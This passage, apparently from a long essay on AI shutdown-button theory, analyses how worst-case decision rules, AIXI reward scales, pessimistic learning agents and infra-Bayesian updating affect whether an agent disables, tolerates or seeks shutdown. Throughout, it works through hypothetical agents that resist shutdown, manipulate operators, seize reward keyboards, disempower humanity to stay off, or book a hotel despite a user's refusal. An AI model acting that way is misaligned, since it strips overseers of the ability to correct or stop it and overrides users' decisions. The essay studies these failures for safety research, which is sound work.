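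There is a wide range between these extremes. Let w be the worst thing that could happen while the agent is running. Ruling out a press is worth 0.8 + 0.2w if w is above 0, and 0.8 otherwise. The agent prefers certain shutdown only when w is below about −400. So if w is between −400 and 0, the agent has little reason to prevent a press and does not seek shutdown. The lower limit depends on e. It is about −100 if e is 0.5, and about −9,900 if e is 0.01.

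The fact-discovering agent falls at the top of this range. It might keep running and find nothing more, which is no better than being shut down, so w is 0. The agent has no special reason to make shutdown impossible, because shutdown is a catastrophe only for an agent that is sure it would do better by staying on.

These rankings can change abruptly. An agent that had never considered the disaster would give up 20.8 to stay on. If it came to think there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that running would cause the disaster, it would give up about 120 to be off. Its operators could not foresee this change from its past behaviour, and anyone who could make it take a new danger seriously could change whether it prefers to have the button pressed.

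### The scale of rewards

A designer can unintentionally determine how an agent ranks shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how this happens with AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can therefore add up to less than 1.

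Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, since an agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death meant a reward of 0 at every later step.

Death implicitly has a reward of 0, even if no designer chose that value, so how the agent regards death depends on the range of its other rewards. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative. Adding the same amount to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but not here, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while the others move. A designer can avoid the problem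 by explicitly including death in the agent's model and choosing a reward for it.

These results concern agents that maximise expected reward, so an agent can strongly favour or avoid shutdown without any worst-case reasoning. Worst-case reasoning changes the reward level at which the agent switches from staying on to preferring shutdown. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, shutdown scores 0, and the agent expects to average 0.9 per step. If it gives weight e = 0.2 to a worst case of no reward, it values running at 0.72. If the designer then subtracts 0.8 from every reward, an expected utility maximiser values running at 0.1 and stays on, while the worst-case agent values it at −0.08 and prefers shutdown.

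The lowest possible reward also determines whether the agent places extra value on guaranteed survival. If rewards can fall to 0, it does not, because the worst possible life is no better than death. If the lowest reward is 0.5, guaranteed survival is worth an extra 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per step.

Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. It can never observe its own death, so its observations favour environments in which it survives. Its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path goes to 0, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. For an expected utility maximiser, this growing confidence would gradually remove the motive to guard against shutdown. A worst-case agent that ranks shutdown last would keep most of the motive. If its estimate of the chance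 of a press fell from 1% to 0.001%, ruling out a press would still be worth about 20, because the worst state would still be possible.

### Death or ignorance

A program that stops making predictions may give no information about what happens next, rather than predict death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop this reading in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace the incomplete probabilities with a set of priors containing every probability function that gives each event at least as much probability as the incomplete one does. Each prior distributes the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

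The agent then follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, which here means assigning all the missing probability to the worst continuation. If all of it is missing at the first step, the set of distributions is exactly an epsilon-contamination, with epsilon equal to the missing amount.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever and death is also worth 0. Otherwise, they differ. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that earns 1 and a risky action that earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The agent weights rewards by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on.

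If the end of the history is death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it is ignorance, the worst the agent can imagine is earning 1 at every later step. The value V of always taking the risk is then

V = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × V),

which gives V = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the risky policy is worth more on this reading, but the calculation shows that it is worth enough more to reverse the choice. The pessimistic agent takes the risk because nothing on its list of possible futures is as bad as being dead.

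| Range of rewards | Value per step of an ended history, read as death | Value per step, read as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0, level with the worst continuation | 0, level with the worst continuation |
| 1 to 2 | 0, worse than any continuation | 1, level with the worst continuation |
| −1 to 0 | 0, level with the best continuation | −1, level with the worst continuation |

On the ignorance reading, the end of a history is exactly as bad as the worst continuation. The agent never strictly prefers certain termination to carrying on, and never treats termination as worse than everything else. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes its choices, so a designer can't accidentally make it avoid or seek termination this way.

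The agent achieves this apparent improvement by failing to understand that it can be switched off. Most agents with a shutdown button could predict a good deal about what would follow a press, for example that the factory would stand idle or that someone else would take over the work. Such an agent would rank shutdown by how much it values those results, not treat it as an unknown. The ignorance reading fits better if the agent has learned only from periods when it was running and has no idea what follows a press.

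Wyeth and Hutter point out that their ignorance reading doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and that the agent might instead scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. It would then ignore the possibility of termination. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that anyone has sufficiently justified the death reading either, and cautions that any application to safety is a long way off.

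### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that this sensitivity to remote disasters made maximin absurd. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) gives the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to turn it down, however good the job is and however unlikely a crash. By the same reasoning, nobody who followed the rule could ever cross a street. Harsanyi objected that maximin makes behaviour depend entirely on very unlikely events, as if the worst were almost certain to happen.

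The agent that shuts itself down to avoid a one-in-a-billion disaster makes the same mistake. Epsilon-contamination reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 10 and death −1,000, an agent that considers the chance of a crash negligible takes the flight only if e, the weight on the worst case, is below about 0.08.

John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Harsanyi's target, agreed that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) gives a counterexample in which one option yields 0 or n and the other yields 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second. When n is 1,000, that means giving up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth, and Rawls accepts that this is irrational for a large enough n.

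Rawls defends the rule only when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin can secure, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He thought that people choosing the basic principles of their society, without knowing what place they would have in it, were in such a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that these people choose only once and can't renegotiate, and that Rawls later considered the first of the three conditions much less important than the other two. On this view, the flight to Chicago shows that maximin is often irrational but doesn't show that it always is.

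Harsanyi's best answer is that maximin is reasonable only where it agrees, or nearly agrees, with expected utility. If a chooser cares little about extra gains and a lot about a terrible loss, the utilities already reflect this. Suppose a safe option is worth 90 and a gamble is worth either 100 or −1,000. An expected utility maximiser takes the safe option whenever the chance of the loss is above about 0.9%, without needing maximin.

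This is convincing when the agent has a usable estimate of that chance. Harsanyi argues that everyone has one in effect, because a person who chooses between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses shows which result they think is at least as likely as the other. But his inference works only for a single choice. Ellsberg's bettors made pairs of choices that no single probability could explain, so Rawls's restriction still has some force where the chances are unknown.

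### Applying Rawls's conditions to the button

An agent that followed Rawls's advice would reason from the worst case only when these features are present. In ordinary cases it would need another rule, and Rawls considers expected value the natural starting point. If its operators' records supported an estimate that the button had a 1% chance of being pressed, the agent would probably treat this as an ordinary case. It would then maximise expected utility, and Thornley's First Theorem would apply.

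When Rawls's conditions hold, the cautious choice depends on how the agent ranks shutdown. An agent that finds shutdown intolerable has a good Rawlsian reason to disable the button if it can secure nearly all the value of its work by doing so. If it instead finds shutdown acceptable and thinks that running might lead to something intolerable, it has an equally good reason to switch itself off. Rawls's conditions concern when caution is reasonable for the agent making the choice, so the cautious choice may still be unsafe for others.

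Rawls also tried to limit maximin by scale, answering some of Harsanyi's moral counterexamples by claiming that the principle is meant for large questions, not small ones. Harsanyi replied that the examples could easily be made larger, and asked how many people would mark the boundary. A designer who wanted an agent to use maximin only for big decisions would have the same difficulty drawing a boundary, and disabling a shutdown button may be a small action with very large consequences.

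### Agents that want to be shut down

If some worst-case agents will seek shutdown anyway, a designer might try to use that tendency. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, with obstacles that make them do useful work first. For example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the agent access in return for completing tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using its new ability against people, so the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

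Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is also easier to specify than most goals, since designers can reward the agent in training whenever it presses the button. Shutting down also ends the agent's efforts, whereas an agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may go on using resources to check.

Martin and colleagues had already suggested a tripwire of this kind, using negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving further. They acknowledged that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous.

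The worst-case agent that fears a disaster while it is running has a similar tripwire. It works until it can guarantee its own shutdown, then switches off. But it wants shutdown only as protection against the disaster. If it came to believe that the disaster could happen whether or not it was running, certain shutdown would score −200 and running −120, so it would no longer switch itself off. An agent with shutdown as its final goal would still want shutdown after that change of belief.

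The main objection to such agents, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that they have a reason to manipulate people into shutting them down. An agent might behave as alarmingly as possible until someone pressed the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure ends with the agent switched off, so designers can adjust its surroundings and try again. Designers could also make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down, for instance by responding with a "slow shutdown" that cuts the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, without switching it off completely.

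This is a good reply if the early failures are small, as in Goldstein and Robinson's example of an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures. It is much weaker for an agent that could do serious harm before anyone reacted. Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether suitable surroundings exist for a superintelligent agent. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents mainly to test the development process and then deploying agents with other goals, but the deployed agents would then lack the tripwire.

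Worst-case reasoning would increase the risk that an agent that wants to be shut down takes dangerous steps to make sure it stays off. Suppose permanent shutdown is worth 100 to the agent, staying on or being restarted is worth 0, and an ordinary press of the shutdown button has a 99% chance of being permanent. With e = 0.2, the agent values an ordinary press at 79.2 and will give up as much as 20.8 for a guarantee that nobody can ever restart it. These scores are the same as for an agent fixated on staying on, with the two outcomes swapped. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an agent seeking such a guarantee might disempower humanity before shutting down or, if it regarded all its copies as itself, try to destroy the world to be sure that none survived.

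They answer that people would probably try to stop the agent, so a straightforward attempt at shutdown is more reliable. The same holds for a worst-case agent that sees how its larger plan could fail. If the plan had a 90% chance of working, the agent would score it at 72 and prefer simply pressing the button. But if the agent were sure that the plan would work, it would choose the plan even at a loss of 20 units of utility, whereas an expected utility maximiser would accept a loss of at most 1.

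## Pessimistic learning agents

A worst-case agent's behaviour depends on which disasters it takes seriously, and an agent that learns about its surroundings has to decide this for itself. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent of this kind to avoid disasters that its designers could not describe in advance, and they proved that it probably would. Their results are about disasters in general, and the applications to the shutdown button below follow from their definitions.

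### How the agent chooses

At each step, the agent takes an action and gets an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world-model gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any history. The agent starts with a prior weight on every model in a long list that includes the true one, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then makes each decision in three stages.

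1. It ranks the models by their current weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
2. For each policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after any history, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model it has kept, with later rewards counting for less. It picks the policy for which this figure is highest. That highest figure is its pessimistic value.
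3. It decides whether to hand the action over to a mentor, who could be a human or a trusted program. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0, the mentor acts. Otherwise the agent does.

Suppose there are three world-models, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two policies.

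| Policy | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | Expected reward | Worst case, β = 0.5 | Worst case, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The agent keeps only model A and is bold when β is 0.5, but keeps both A and B and is steady when β is 0.8. The models it keeps act as its set of priors, so its rule is maxmin expected utility with a set of priors that changes as it learns. This pessimism is less absurd than the kind Harsanyi attacked, because if every model the agent keeps puts the chance of a plane crash at one in ten million, the agent uses that probability too.

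Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to 0. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, no matter how high β is.

### Why it avoids the unprecedented

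Let μ be the true world-model, and let E be an event that has never happened. Let μ_E be a model that is identical to μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Cohen and Hutter's list contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can also recognise E from the agent's history and latest action within suitable limits, μ_E is on the list and has some weight.

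Until E happens, μ and μ_E make exactly the same predictions. No evidence before then can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays constant however much the agent observes.

If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent must have kept μ_E, because the models it discards have a combined weight below 1 − β. Any policy that would cause E now therefore has a worst case of 0. The agent prefers a policy with a worst case above 0 if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor, so it does not cause E itself.

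The agent could drop μ_E only if the weight of μ_E fell to 1 − β or below, and the weight of the truth would have to fall in proportion. Bayes' rule makes a big fall unlikely: the chance that the truth's weight ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. So the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model and c_E is the weight of μ_E divided by the weight of μ.

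The product c_E × w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. If that weight is 0.001, an agent with β = 0.99 gets no guarantee, since the formula gives a negative number. With β = 0.99999, the guarantee is 99%. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers could let the mentor choose every action for a while, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. But the true model's weight can't exceed 1 and c_E stays fixed, so the bound on the chance of failure can't fall below (1 − β)/c_E.

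Two corollaries follow. First, with at least the probability above, an unprecedented event E is not "possibly instrumentally useful", meaning that there is no future history in which the agent causes E and still expects a positive value. The agent therefore has no reason to work towards E as a step in a longer plan. Second, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to 0, provided that a program within the limits can tell which actions those are.

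### The first attempt on the button

Let E be the event that the agent disables its shutdown button for the first time. Suppose running is worth 0.8, shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 0.1 under Leave and 0.01 under Prevent. If μ is true, Leave is worth 0.72 and Prevent is worth 0.792. If μ_E is true, Leave is still worth 0.72 but Prevent is worth 0. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models scores Prevent at 0 and leaves the button alone. It would leave the button alone even if a press were 99% likely under Leave, because Leave would still score 0.008. An expected reward maximiser that gave μ_E a weight of 0.001 and μ the rest would value Prevent at about 0.791 and disable the button.

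The theorem covers any event that the agent's models can detect, even one its designers haven't thought of, as long as β is high enough for that event. Designers therefore don't have to tell the agent that the button matters. This is an advantage over training an aversion to manipulation, which Thornley worries might not extend to decoy buttons or disobedient copies.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal reason to expect restraint. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards into a keyboard. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever number someone types, or that it is how satisfied the operators are. If the first model is right, the agent should seize the keyboard and then control anything that might take it away. An expected reward maximiser has reason to try seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward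 from seizing it, because the operators would be unhappy and the second model would then predict a low reward. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and they ask readers to demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

### Where the protection runs out

The guarantee no longer holds once the event has a precedent. If the mentor disables the button for maintenance and the rewards continue, that refutes μ_E. Disabling the button just before the operators press it may still be unprecedented, but a model in which only this narrower event is fatal is more complicated and probably has less weight. If its prior weight is 0.00001, the agent with β = 0.99999 is not guaranteed to avoid the narrower event.

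Persuasion is harder to cover than sabotage. A useful agent will have reassured its operators hundreds of times, and a message that persuades them not to press the shutdown button may look much like its earlier reassurances. Whether the message counts as manipulation may depend on what the operators would otherwise have done, so a program that reads the agent's history might not be able to classify it.

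The first shutdown may be unprecedented too. If the agent has to do something to shut down, such as run a script, then complying for the first time is also an event that might be followed by zero reward forever. "Runs the shutdown script" is about as simple a description as "disables the button", so a value of β high enough to prevent sabotage could easily be high enough to prevent compliance, and the theorem doesn't distinguish the two cases. Designers could build a button that cuts the power without the agent's help, or they could rehearse shutdowns while the mentor is in control, restarting the agent each time, to set a precedent for shutdown without setting one for sabotage.

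Real shutdown also fits the model poorly. Cohen and Hutter's agent never stops acting, and they assume that its true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They need this assumption to show that the pessimistic value is 0 only finitely often, but a permanent shutdown worth 0 violates it. If the agent comes to consider it possible that the button is certain to be pressed when left alone, Leave also has a worst case of 0, and the mentor has to decide. Deferring to the mentor is better than fighting for control of the button, but it puts a lot of trust in the mentor.

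The theorem does not constrain what the mentor does. A mentor who would disable the button can do so whenever the agent defers, which also sets a precedent for the agent. The corollary about the mentor's behaviour is weak because it excludes only actions that the mentor has no chance of taking, and a human has some chance of taking almost any action.

Later work found a related weakness in how developers train language models. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for straying too far from a base policy, which predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. Staying close to such a prediction is evidently less safe than staying close to the trusted policy itself.

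Finally, the agent can run only with a very simple list of models. Cohen and Hutter hope for tractable approximations, but an approximation might well lose μ_E, the model that matters here. μ_E is more complicated than μ and never predicts anything better until it is too late, so a learner with limited memory is likely to discard it.

### Which of Thornley's conditions it breaks

At any one time, the agent gives each policy a single score, so its preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It cares only about rewards, so it is also indifferent to having tried to manipulate the shutdown button.

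A pessimistic agent's random deferral violates one of Thornley's background assumptions, not one of the six named conditions. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one. When the pessimistic agent defers, its mentor acts for it and may choose an action that the agent likes less than another available one. Suppose the agent prefers Prevent, defers with probability 0.2, and has a mentor who always leaves the button alone. Then the agent chooses Prevent only 80% of the time, so it doesn't choose Prevent reliably. But the probability of deferring goes to 0, so this protection fades.

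The agent also violates Backward Induction. It plans as if it will always follow its own policy, but the mentor will sometimes choose instead and new evidence may change which models the agent keeps, so its predictions of its next choice can be wrong. Correcting them would not make it more willing to disable the button, since Prevent would still have a worst case of 0.

An agent that keeps μ_E leaves the button alone because it believes that Prevent might ruin everything that follows. The First Theorem doesn't describe this agent's situation, because in Thornley's model Prevent, Leave and Cause change only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards. If the agent ever disabled the button and nothing bad followed, it would lose that belief, and the theorem would describe its situation much better.

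### Infra-Bayesianism

Cohen and Hutter assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't assume this, because the world is more complicated than anything they can model. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that an agent can't contain a perfect model of itself, and that two agents usually can't both contain models of each other. An ordinary Bayesian agent is nevertheless certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly right.

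An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits. A hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the others. It then corresponds to a convex set of probability functions, containing every one that fits the claim. The agent has a prior over such hypotheses and values a policy at

Σ wᵢ × (the lowest expected utility under any probability function in Cᵢ),

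where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i and Cᵢ is its set. Kosoy notes that the agent could equally well merge all the sets into one by picking a member of each and averaging them in every possible way. For a single choice, then, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Epsilon-contamination is the special case with two hypotheses: one that gives exact probabilities and one that says nothing.

The agent can learn which hypotheses hold and rely on them, so it assumes the worst only about what they leave open. Suppose U is worth 100 and P is worth 0. One hypothesis is that operators press the button at most 10% of the time if left alone, and the other sets no limit. If the agent gives them equal weight, it scores Leave at 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45. If cutting a wire would lower the chance of a press to a known 5%, the agent would give up as much as 50 to cut it. Once it is sure of the 10% limit,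 Leave scores 90, but the agent would still give up as much as 5 to cut the wire.

### Consistency and refusals

Updating each prior in a set separately can make an agent abandon its plans. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching a scale and an offset to each probability function. The scale is how likely the agent was to end up where it is, and the offset is the expected utility of the branches that the evidence has ruled out. In Siniscalchi's urn, with 30 amber balls and 60 blue or green, the agent plans to bet on blue if the ball isn't green. Let q be the chance of green. After learning that the ball isn't green, the agent still counts q for the win it would have had if the ball were green. Betting on blue scores (2/3 − q) + q = 2/3. Betting on amber scores 1/3 + q, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent still bets on blue.

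This consistency is less attractive when the evidence is a human refusal. The hotel-booking assistant, for example, thinks its user gives the wrong answer between 0% and 5% of the time. If it updates prior by prior, it obeys a "no" but would give up 1.55 to avoid hearing one. If it uses the infra-Bayesian update, it compares whole plans. Asking and obeying scores 38.45 at worst, whereas asking and then booking regardless scores 40. It therefore books even after a "no", and it no longer has any reason to avoid the question because it will ignore the answer. This calculation follows from the update rule and assumes that the assistant treats the refusal only as information.

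Kosoy and Appel have written little about shutdown buttons specifically. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy argues that a fully independent superintelligence is easier to align than a deliberately restricted one, which suggests that a shutdown button would not be the main safeguard. Kosoy's work on delegative reinforcement learning is closer to Cohen and Hutter's work. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 result of Kosoy's that limits the losses of an agent with access to an expert mentor, in simpler environments where some mistakes are irreversible. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* lists both delegative reinforcement learning and infra-Bayesianism among the main ideas in Kosoy's research programme.

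### Recent results

The newest theoretical result concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options. Kosoy introduced the infra-Bayesian version in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each option, and an adversary picks from that set in every round. The learner's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for one linear version. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, which is about as slow as possible, so its average regret per round shrinks towards 0. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard. An efficient worst-case learner improves on Cohen and Hutter's uncomputable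 one, but choices in a bandit problem don't affect later rounds, so the learner has no option comparable to disabling a shutdown button.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a bandit problem with a trap, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes pays −1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not. The table gives results for the Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

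| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times as high, at 39.6, which is what an agent would lose by pulling the worse arm 99 times. The more clearly it learned which arm gave more reward, the more reason it had to suspect that arm was a trap. It avoided the trap only because Aryal and colleagues had included it among the agent's hypotheses, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids sabotage only if it keeps a model in which sabotage is fatal.

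### Language models and ambiguity

Language models show some aversion to ambiguity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with an unknown chance, matched for expected value, and varied the size of the prize. They report "near-complete ambiguity aversion" in models that reason before answering. When the chances were known, however, one of these models, Qwen3-4B, switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum, and it barely distorted the probabilities.

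Maxmin expected utility predicts averaging over known chances and avoiding unknown ones, but the test can't measure how strong the aversion is, because even a slight dislike of ambiguity decides every choice when two bets are otherwise equal. Ellsberg probed the strength by asking people whether they would still prefer the known urn if it had only 49 winning balls. The aversion was also easy to shift. Prompting Qwen3-4B to act sad increased it modestly, while adding a "sadness" signal to the model's internal activations reduced it, most of all when the prize was large.
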